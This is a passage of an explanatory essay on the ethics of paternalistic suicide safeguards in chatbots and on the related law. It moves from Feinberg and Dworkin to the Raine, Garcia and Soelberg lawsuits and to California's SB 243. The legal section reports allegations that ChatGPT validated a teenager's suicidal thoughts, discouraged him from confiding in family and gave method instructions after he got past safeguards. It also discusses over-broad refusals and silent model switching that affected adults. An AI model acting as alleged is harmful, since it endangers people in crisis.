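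Feinberg thinks a wish to die by suicide must be "presumed to be both nonvoluntary and harmful to others until shown otherwise". A stronger presumption requires better evidence to overturn. In later work he added that the standard should rise with the size of the danger and how hard the harm is to undo.

One difficulty is that voluntariness comes in degrees, while permission to interfere is all or nothing. Two people whose judgement differs only slightly could fall on opposite sides of the threshold for interference, and one would lose a freedom that the other kept. A short delay for both makes the exact position of the threshold matter less.

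In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who defended precedent autonomy) finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is that interference usually does more harm than good, which supports only a presumption against it. The second is that choosing for oneself is valuable whatever one chooses. Dworkin then asks which restrictions fully rational people would accept as insurance against their own lapses. He suggests they would accept some on decisions that are dangerous and irreversible, or made under extreme pressure.

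This leads Dworkin to reject an absolute ban on suicide but accept an enforced waiting period. He imagines a "Suicide Board", made up of a psychologist and a member chosen by the applicant, which would have to meet the applicant but could not veto the decision. He would leave mountaineers alone, because a ban would take away something central to their lives. A seat belt, which he admits he often didn't wear, takes almost nothing away from driving.

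In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly defends coercion much more broadly. She argues that people choose so irrationally that they often defeat their own goals, and that governments could often serve those goals better by stopping them. In *Moral Paternalism* (Conly, 2018), she explains that paternalists generally define a person's welfare by that person's own goals. That definition works well for a smoker who hopes to be healthy at 70, but less well for someone whose goal is to die, unless the goal is temporary or doesn't reflect what they really want. Establishing that would require something like Feinberg's test.

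At the other extreme, Jessica Flanigan's *Seat Belt Mandates and Paternalism* (2017) argues that seat belt laws are unjust and that officials should not enforce them. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are Seatbelt Mandates Unduly Paternalistic?* describes her perspective as broadly libertarian. Most opponents of paternalism concede that seat belt laws are acceptable, but Flanigan's position is more consistent. If an adult may climb a dangerous mountain, it is hard to explain why the same adult may not drive to it unbelted. Dworkin answers that banning the climb would take away far more than requiring a seat belt does. This seems right, although it means accepting that a small enough burden can justify overriding a competent choice.

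Protections against suicide can be justified without that concession. Feinberg's approach can justify interrupting someone long enough to find out whether their choice is voluntary, while leaving informed, competent adults free to take risks.

### Many people carry a burden for the sake of a few

Mill opposed limiting the number of pubs to reduce drunkenness, because this "exposes all to an inconvenience" on account of the people who would drink too much. Dworkin calls a restriction "impure" paternalism when it also limits people it isn't meant to benefit. He suggests that impure paternalism may need a stronger justification, since those people can't be told that the restriction is for their own good. A chatbot that refuses to give details of suicide methods fits this description, because many of the people it refuses are in no danger.

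Supporters can reply that the burden is small, but small burdens add up at the scale of a popular chatbot. Suppose that refusing a million requests prevents one death, and that each refusal makes a safe user search for ten more minutes. Together, those users lose about 19 years. If the person saved would have lived another 50 years, simple addition favours refusing. If each user loses half an hour instead, the total is 57 years and addition favours answering. Many philosophers reject this kind of addition, because no user loses more than half an hour, while one person would lose their life.

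A better reply is that people can move between the many and the few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes a contractualist argument, which justifies a rule by asking what everyone would agree to. Since anyone can become depressed, people might all accept at least short-term interventions to prevent suicide. Someone who finds a barrier ugly this year may need it in ten years. This argument supports mild protections better than severe ones, because people would also want to guard against being wrongly locked in a hospital.

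### Watching for danger invades privacy

Unlike a bridge barrier, software that screens for suicide risk has to examine every user's conversations. The great majority of users are safe, but false alarms may expose some of their conversations to human reviewers.

Mill accepted some surveillance to make poisoning harder to hide. He would have let the law require sellers of poison to record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. But such a record deters people who fear getting caught, so it would do little to deter someone who means to harm only themselves. In that case, the loss of privacy would bring less protection.

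The best reply is that a chatbot can detect danger without telling anyone about it. It can respond to a warning sign within the conversation, and the company can delete the label marking that sign soon afterwards without showing it to staff. Some protections don't involve detection. A chatbot that refuses to give anyone working details of suicide methods doesn't need to judge which users are suicidal.

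That last option increases the burden on safe users. To give novelists fuller answers than people in crisis, a company has to tell them apart, and doing so more accurately requires monitoring both groups more closely. For the most dangerous details, a rule that treats everyone alike seems better, because few people have a good reason to get them from a general chatbot. The same rule would be far too blunt for conversations about grief, depression or a character's death in a novel.

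### Protection can drive people away from help

Alexandre Baril, a Canadian scholar who has written about his own suicidality, argues that prevention itself keeps suicidal people silent. *Suicidism* (Baril, 2020) is named for a system of oppression that he thinks suicidal people face. In his account, professionals invite them to talk only to change their minds, and those who disclose can lose their liberty, their job or custody of their children. Baril (2024) says he hid his own suicidal thoughts from therapists because of such consequences. He also cites interviews by the lawyer Susan Stefan, whose interviewees agreed that the more determined they were to die, the more they hid it.

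Baril also questions a common defence of coercion, that survivors are later grateful. He argues that the public hears mainly from people who have recovered and tell a story of hope, while those who are still suicidal have good reason to keep quiet. If so, public expressions of gratitude show that some people eventually welcomed the intervention, but not how many.

Some clinicians share part of this concern. Speaking of Suicide's *Involuntary Hospitalization* (2013) warns therapists that a client they hospitalize by force may never confide in a professional again. *Reweighing the Ethical Tradeoffs in the Involuntary Hospitalization of Suicidal Patients*, by Borecky, Thomsen and Dubov, argues that the harms of the practice are often neglected.

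This objection is strongest against measures triggered by disclosure, such as a police visit or an account lock. Barriers and refusals that apply to everyone give nobody a reason to hide their feelings, because hiding them does not change the protection. A company can therefore withhold dangerous details without punishing honesty, as long as it responds to disclosure with something the user might want, such as a longer conversation or help contacting a friend.

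Baril says that he fully supports suicide prevention and that more open discussion could make it work better. He expects that some suicidal people, "if not a majority", would like help to stop feeling suicidal. He disagrees with mainstream prevention about those who would not.

### Some wishes to die are settled

Canada, the Netherlands and several US states let doctors help certain patients to die. Their laws are based on the idea that a competent, informed person can have a lasting wish to die, so a protection that treats every wish to die as a symptom seems to conflict with those laws.

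Baril thinks these laws unjustly divide people into two classes, by helping some who are ill or disabled to die while keeping other suicidal people alive, by force if necessary. He would make assisted suicide available to suicidal people as one option among several, with counselling and safeguards. Some disability advocates see the same inconsistency but draw the opposite conclusion, that the law should protect disabled people's lives as firmly as anyone else's.

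Whichever side is right, assisted-dying laws don't justify giving out methods on request. They generally rely on doctors who examine the patient, check for pressure from relatives and confirm that the wish persists, which is close to the impartial panel Feinberg had in mind. A chatbot can't make these checks, because it may not know who is typing, whether they are depressed or who else is in the room. It can still explain honestly what the law allows and which doctor to ask. Refusing to discuss the subject at all would fail a patient who has a legal choice to make.

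This reply doesn't satisfy a person who has a settled wish to die but doesn't qualify for assisted dying under any law. Protections obstruct that person's voluntary choice, and a soft paternalist has to admit that this is a real loss of freedom. The defence is that nobody can reliably tell this person from the many others whose crisis will pass, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. If a protection wrongly delays someone, they can still decide later, but a death can't be reversed.

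### Refusing, altering, informing and stopping

The word "non-bypassable" covers four kinds of act that limit liberty to very different degrees:

- Refusing to help, as when a chatbot withholds details of a method.
- Altering the environment for everyone, as when a city puts a barrier on a bridge.
- Informing on a person, as when a company tells a relative or the police.
- Physically stopping someone, as when an officer holds them back or a hospital detains them.

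Refusing to help limits liberty least, because the person keeps every option they had before they asked, nobody touches them, and nobody else learns their secret. Mill explicitly allowed people to keep away from conduct they disapproved of. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, whom Baril discusses, opposed nearly all coercive suicide prevention, but he accepted only a right to be left alone, not a claim on other people's services. Baril replies that a right is of little use without practical support. Even if that is true of some rights, it would take a much stronger argument to show that a company must give instructions for suicide to a stranger whose state of mind it can't assess.

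Companies also have a weaker claim to free-speech arguments than private individuals do. In an essay for UnHerd (2025), Katherine Dee compares ChatGPT with early internet forums, whose defenders said that adults had a right to discuss suicide with one another. Dee argues that a mass-market product takes on duties that a forum didn't have, because its maker designs it to hold people's attention. Mill thought that people should be free to recommend anything that others are free to do, but he was unsure whether this extended to someone who makes a living from the advice.

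A refusal can still wrong somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts withholding information as an interference with liberty if the person has a right to it. A refusal is worse when no other source is available, because it then amounts to a ban. It is also worse when the chatbot disguises it as a complete answer, because the user won't know to look elsewhere.

A novelist may need help writing about a character's despair but does not need the working details of a suicide method. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published in September 2025, says that the model should help an adult with such a story. A nurse who asks which symptoms after an overdose need urgent treatment may be looking after a patient at that moment, so refusing could harm the patient. A researcher who asks which restrictions have lowered suicide rates needs the evidence in order to prevent deaths.

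Nurses and researchers sometimes need information that a general chatbot shouldn't give everyone. A company could offer them a separate service and check their credentials. Mill opposed demanding a medical certificate from every buyer of poison, because this would make it "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain the poison for legitimate uses. Checking only those who ask for specialist detail would avoid most of this problem, though a freelance researcher might still find it hard to qualify.

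Altering the environment goes further than refusing, because it can remove an option people already had, but it treats everyone alike and accuses no one. Informing on a person permanently takes away their control over who knows something very private.

Physically stopping someone restricts their liberty most, so it needs the best evidence. Speaking of Suicide points out that neither a desire to die nor persistent suicidal thoughts is enough to show imminent risk, the standard for commitment in many American states. Commitment standards vary. *Holding the Guardrails on Involuntary Commitment* (Coleman, 2024) describes how Indiana requires a "substantial risk" of harm for someone who is an active danger, but only that a person be "in danger of coming to harm" if they can't function independently. Holding a stranger back from a ledge for a minute is much easier to justify than detaining them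 for a week, because there is no time to ask questions first and the person loses far less if the judgement was wrong.

### Adults moved to another model without being asked

In September 2025, many adults who paid for ChatGPT complained that it was switching them to a different model when they wrote about emotional subjects. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that could move a sensitive or emotional message to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which would handle it with extra care. Each switch applied only to a single message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

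The Decoder reports that OpenAI had earlier said the safeguard was for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower category than emotional subjects. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reports that users could not turn the safeguard off or easily tell when a switch had happened.

In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber wrote that the model switches were disrupting ongoing projects and asked for a way to opt out. A petition, *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT*, argued that the system took a creative partner away from writers and censored consenting adults. These accounts show that the switching affected people who believed they were in no danger, but not how many such people there were or whether the new replies were worse. Some users had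 also been very attached to the older GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, people spoke of losing friendships and romantic relationships (Fortune, 2025).

That September, OpenAI wrote that its staff used the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults" for their aim of extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised adults more autonomy and said the company was not "the elected moral police of the world".

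Switching models when a user was in danger was consistent with that aim, which does not extend to allowing harm. Silently switching whenever an adult became emotional is much harder to reconcile with it, because grief and anger are not evidence that someone's choices are involuntary. Users could ask which model was active, but few would think to ask unless they already suspected a switch.

OpenAI could have addressed most of the complaint by notifying users when it changed the model and letting them change back unless there were signs of danger. Someone in crisis might take a notice as a warning to say less next time, but neutral wording would help, such as a line explaining that a different model is answering this message. Each switch lasted for only one message, so a mistaken switch did much less damage than a mistaken ban would have.

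### A test for protections that cannot be switched off

The arguments above suggest six things to check before imposing a protection on an adult who hasn't agreed to it. Two come from Feinberg and Dworkin: how severe and irreversible the harm is, and how much doubt there is that the choice is voluntary. These limit how intrusive the protection may be. Evidence of benefit and the burden on other people show whether the protection is worth having. The last two, a way to appeal and a limit on duration, reduce the damage when the judgement is wrong.

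Dworkin adds two rules for applying a test like this. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people, and they must choose the least restrictive measure that achieves the purpose, even if it is expensive. The table applies the test to four protections, all meant to prevent death, so they don't differ in the severity of the harm they address.

| | Bridge barrier | Refusing method details | Alert without consent | Account lock |
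|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt that the choice is voluntary | High for people in crisis | High for people in crisis, little for most others | Rests on a reading of one person's messages | Rests on a reading of one person's messages |
| Evidence of benefit | Strong at the site | Indirect | None yet for chatbots | None, and it may cut off help |
| Cost to others | Money and part of the view | Small if the refusal is narrow | Lost privacy and trust | Lost work and conversations |
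| Appeal | None, and little need for one | Possible if the chatbot misread the question | Too late once someone has read it | Possible if staff respond quickly |
| Duration | Permanent | Permanent for instructions | One message, but the contact can't unlearn it | Until someone lifts it |

The autonomy objection to a bridge barrier is weak. The barrier is permanent and allows no appeal, but people can still cross the bridge, and the evidence that it prevents deaths at that site is better than the evidence for any of the other protections. The main argument against a particular barrier is that the money might save more lives elsewhere.

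Refusing method details also passes, even though the evidence is much weaker, because it deprives people of so little. The refusal has to stay narrow. If a chatbot turns away a nurse's question about symptoms, it should reconsider when the nurse explains why they are asking, but it should never give instructions for suicide, whatever the explanation.

Sending an alert without the user's consent is usually unjustified, because the company is acting on an uncertain reading of the user's words and can't take the message back. Consent given beforehand justifies the alert, since the user has chosen both the alert and who receives it. Without that consent, an alert is justified only when an attempt is already under way and there is little doubt about the danger.

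Dworkin offers a rough standard for how often coercion may be mistaken: "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". Taken literally, this requires that at least two thirds of the people a measure restricts be people it saves from ruin. In the earlier example of a detector with 99% specificity, only 12% of the people flagged were at risk, and restricting them would not save them all. Two thirds is probably too strict for a delay of a few minutes, which barely inconveniences someone who is not at risk, but it seems about right for an alert to a relative or a forced stay in hospital.

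Locking the whole account fails for nearly everyone, for the same reasons as a ban. The company can almost always do something less restrictive, such as refusing the dangerous request or pausing one conversation for a few hours, and leave the rest of the account working. It should explain its decision to the user, let them reach a human reviewer, and keep crisis help and their own files available to them throughout.

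### Minors

The objections apply somewhat differently to children. Mill limited his principle to adults, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reversed the burden of proof for children, so that anyone who opposes a protection must justify leaving it out. Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see they were wise. OpenAI's 2025 policy follows similar reasoning in putting teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom.

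Being a minor changes the test's starting point on voluntariness, because a 14-year-old has less experience than an adult of how moods pass and more trouble giving weight to the distant future. Restrictions that would be excessive for an adult, such as limits on graphic fiction about suicide, can be reasonable at that age. These restrictions also end when the person turns 18.

An ineffective protection is still ineffective when the user is a minor, and alerting a violent parent is still unsafe. Feinberg warns that even children, after a certain point, should not be "treated as children", or they will never learn to make decisions as adults. A 17-year-old should therefore be told the reason for a restriction and have some say in it, including who would receive an alert. Adults mistaken for teenagers need a quick way to correct the error without revealing anything about themselves except their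 age.

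## Legal responsibility when the user defeats a safeguard

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had fed his paranoid delusions for months. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court over her death, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court over his. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit because of the first, and Seeborg refused in April 2026. He noted that what OpenAI knew about the risk of self-harm might differ from what it knew about the risk of harm to others (Daily Journal, 2026). That difference matters because a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew.

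In most lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, the user and the person harmed are the same. If that person got past a safeguard, the court has to decide whether they are better seen as a customer who broke the rules or as the person the safeguard was meant to protect.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. According to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), the suit alleges that ChatGPT made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and eventually gave him instructions and encouragement. The parents are suing for wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

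The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems recognised how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune (2025)). They say OpenAI already had technology for blocking users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to apply it to conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that the company had relaxed its self-harm safeguards before Adam died.

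Among other things, the parents asked the court to order refusals that users cannot bypass and an automatic end to any conversation about suicide methods. Ending conversations automatically would be the kind of "hard stop" that Saltz and Leibowicz warn against.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT", which it said had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). The company also said that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI service.

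OpenAI blamed "misuse" in the part of its answer that drew the most attention, as Booth (2025) reported in *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology*. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, the company cited terms that require parental consent for under-18s and prohibit self-harm queries and bypassing its safeguards.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response disturbing. He objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (TechSpot, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). OpenAI said the complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively and that the court needed the full picture (PC Gamer). The full transcripts are under seal, so the public can't check either account.

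The referrals could help either side. They suggest that OpenAI tried to protect Adam, but also that ChatGPT detected signs of danger more than 100 times and continued the conversations. How much they help OpenAI depends largely on what else ChatGPT wrote. If the family can prove that ChatGPT gave dangerous instructions an hour after giving a helpline number, the number does little to offset them.

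The case has moved slowly. On February 3, 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined it with 11 others for pretrial work and trial. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to run them, and barred challenges to the complaints in the meantime. The assigned judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were by then about two dozen suits, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. Reports up to October 2026 mention no trial date or ruling on the misuse defence.

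### Misuse that a company can foresee

A manufacturer can be liable even if someone used its product wrongly. A California jury deciding whether a design is defective considers how safe the product is when people use or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A company that relies on misuse as a defence has to prove the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have expected it.

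If the court sees Adam as a wrongdoer, his breach of the terms shows that he used ChatGPT in a way OpenAI had forbidden and tried to prevent. If it sees him as someone OpenAI had to protect, the same terms count against the company, which had no reason to ban self-harm and circumvention unless it expected them. The second reading seems stronger because California law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and a clause in the terms of use does very little to protect a teenager who wants to die.

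The family still has to show what OpenAI could have foreseen before Adam's death in April 2025. The company published its warning about long conversations that August and its estimate of how many users discuss suicide in October, so internal documents from before his death will probably matter more than either.

Courts have ruled on defeated safeguards before, mostly in cases about factories. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that the maker of a moulding machine was not liable for an injury after the factory cut a hole in the safety gate. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn of the danger of using its machine without the guard.

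In both cases the employer had physically changed the machine, whereas a chatbot user only types messages, which is what the product is for. *Robinson* is therefore a poor match. OpenAI can reply that deliberately misleading a chatbot isn't ordinary use. But a chatbot company can be expected to consider why a suicidal user might lie, just as designers of machine guards have to consider why a worker might defeat the guard.

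### Does suicide break the chain of causation?

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. The rule has several exceptions. A defendant can be liable if its wrongdoing produced a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse to die. Hospitals and jails can be liable because they have custody of the person and a duty to keep them safe. Many courts also recognise an exception when the risk of suicide is what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

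The traditional rule presumes that suicide is a free choice unless someone proves otherwise, the reverse of Feinberg's presumption. A court that follows the traditional rule will hold the user responsible for the final act, while a court that sees the user as in crisis will ask whether the product worsened the crisis or removed a chance of surviving it.

OpenAI's best Californian precedent may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). After a 24-year-old man died by suicide, his parents sued the pastors who had counselled him. The state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent his suicide or refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT isn't a therapist either. But the pastors were accused mainly of doing too little, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son. A manufacturer also owes its users a reasonably safe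 product whether or not it has a special relationship with them.

The families of several people who died by suicide have sued Amazon in Washington State for selling the product used in the deaths. They allege the company kept selling it after learning customers were using it to end their lives. Amazon argued that the product was legal and not defective, and that the buyers knew it was dangerous. In a similar case in 2023, *McCarthy v. Amazon*, a federal judge accepted that Amazon had no duty to warn people of a danger they already knew about.

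In the state cases, an appeals court ruled for Amazon in *Scott v. Amazon* in 2024, but the Washington Supreme Court revived the families' claims in February 2026. It held that suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation, which leaves a jury to decide whether the deaths were a foreseeable result of the company's negligence. The families still have to prove their case, and the decision does not bind courts in California.

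The families in *Scott* allege that Amazon had no safeguard for its customers to defeat, which makes their case easier than *Raine* in one respect. It is harder in another, because an order reveals much less about a customer than months of conversation with a chatbot. If a jury could find that Amazon should have foreseen these deaths, OpenAI will struggle to persuade a judge that no jury could find the same about ChatGPT.

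Even if suicide does not break the chain of causation, the family has to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the death. OpenAI's claim that Adam found information elsewhere is the legal version of the substitution argument, which says that ChatGPT made no difference if he would have died in the same way without it. But access to another source doesn't prove that he would have, because the family also blames ChatGPT for encouraging him and isolating him from people who could have helped.

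### Dividing the blame

California lets a jury divide responsibility under a rule called comparative fault:

compensation = total damages × (1 − the user's share of the fault)

Under California's comparative fault rule, if a jury set damages for a user's death at $10 million and assigned the user 30% of the fault, the family would receive $7 million. The California Supreme Court applied this rule to defective products in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), in which a driver had died after being thrown from a car with an allegedly defective door latch. General Motors had introduced evidence that the driver had been drinking and had not used the shoulder harness or the door lock.

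A suicidal user who ignored available protections could bear part of the blame, like a driver who did the same. Juries judge a child by what they would expect of a reasonable child of the same age and experience, so a 16-year-old's share should be smaller than an adult's but need not be zero.

The New Jersey Supreme Court took a different view in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988). It refused to let medical staff blame a suicidal patient for injuring herself, because they had a duty to prevent that injury. This reasoning is close to giving self-endangering users their own threat model. But the staff had admitted the patient and knew her history, whereas a chatbot company has not taken charge of its users in the same way. *Cowan* would therefore fit a product sold for mental health support better than a general chatbot.

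In an article shared by the law firm Crowell & Moring, a lawyer says that the division of fault between AI companies and their users is still untested. Comparative fault allows a jury to find that someone broke the rules and also deserved protection, which is harder under the other doctrines. But it also requires jurors to assign a percentage of the blame to a person who was in despair.

### Section 230 and the Garcia case

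Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a forum member posts dangerous advice, the forum is usually not liable for it. A chatbot writes its own replies, so families argue that the company is responsible for them.

OpenAI has raised Section 230 in *Raine*. A company could argue that a user who worked to get a forbidden answer is the real source of that answer, since it depended on the user's prompts. That argument treats the user as a wrongdoer who used the chatbot to produce harmful text. If the user is instead the person owed protection, the text is part of what the company supplied, and the claim is about a faulty product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap from a lawsuit over the design of a Snapchat feature. That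 reasoning should help the families, because much of their case concerns how OpenAI designed and tested ChatGPT.

In the best-known earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to one of its characters. The company mainly argued that free-speech law, rather than Section 230, protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

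Conway also kept Character.AI's two founders and Google in the case, according to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia. The lawsuit accused Google of substantially helping the company. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges can follow her reasoning but do not have to. The case also offers little guidance on misuse, because Garcia's main complaint was that the app lacked adequate protections for children, not that her son had found a way past them.

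### The later lawsuits

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed *Raine* in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of these seven people had died by suicide, and the claims included negligence, assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter (Fortune (2025)). In March 2026 Edelson PC filed what it calls the first wrongful death suit over Google's Gemini, for the father of a 36-year-old man in Florida. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother later sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's death.

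The largest group of complaints came in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 filed on two days. One is a proposed class action over children's data, and four are private suits that Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed on October 14. Tech Justice Law's announcement (2026) covers three of those four, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

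The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed the other eight complaints, each in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits and share outside lawyers. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and its complaint seeks to hold Altman personally liable (Florida Attorney General).

The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints also call some guardrails easy to circumvent. In a wrongful death case, OpenAI can try to shift blame to the user by pointing out that they got past a safeguard. That same fact helps a state argue that the company made misleading claims, because a safeguard that is easy to defeat may not work as well as the company said. The states also don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death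 to show that OpenAI misled consumers, so who was responsible for the final act matters much less.

Cases about harm to third parties raise different problems. A woman whose former partner harassed her, allegedly with ChatGPT's help, persuaded a California judge to order OpenAI to keep his account locked for several weeks (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). That order restricts the user to protect someone else. In a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI would find it harder to claim ignorance in *Raine*, where, by its own count, ChatGPT referred the user to help more than 100 times.

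### What the chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, tells operators of companion chatbots what to do before anyone is hurt, whereas lawsuits apply older rules afterward. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The operator must publish the protocol, which must include a crisis referral when a user expresses such thoughts. The operator must also clearly notify users that they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. For users the operator knows are minors, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours.

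The law covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and exempts bots that only do jobs such as customer service. A general chatbot that people use as a companion could fall within that definition, but its maker could plausibly argue otherwise. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They have to show that the violation caused the injury, so the same disputes about causation arise again.

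New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer those users to crisis services. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

| | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | A published protocol to prevent harmful content, with crisis referrals | A protocol to detect danger and refer users to crisis services |
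| What triggers a referral | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The same |
| Who can enforce it | Injured users | The attorney general |
| Users who evade safeguards | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Neither law excuses a company because a user broke its terms, and neither requires a safeguard to withstand someone trying to defeat it. Under both laws, the duty to refer depends on what the user expresses, so a user who hides their intent may never trigger it. California's duty to prevent harmful content is broader and could protect that user too. The extent of that protection depends on whether courts require only that the company had a reasonable protocol or also that the protocol worked.

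Another Californian law, AB 316, bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so OpenAI could plead misuse.

From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number could mislead regulators, just as it could mislead a jury in *Raine*. An operator whose chatbot referred one teenager to a helpline 100 times and then gave in would report 100 referrals. Regulators would learn much more if operators had to test their safeguards against simulated users who persistently try to get past them, and report how often the safeguards held.
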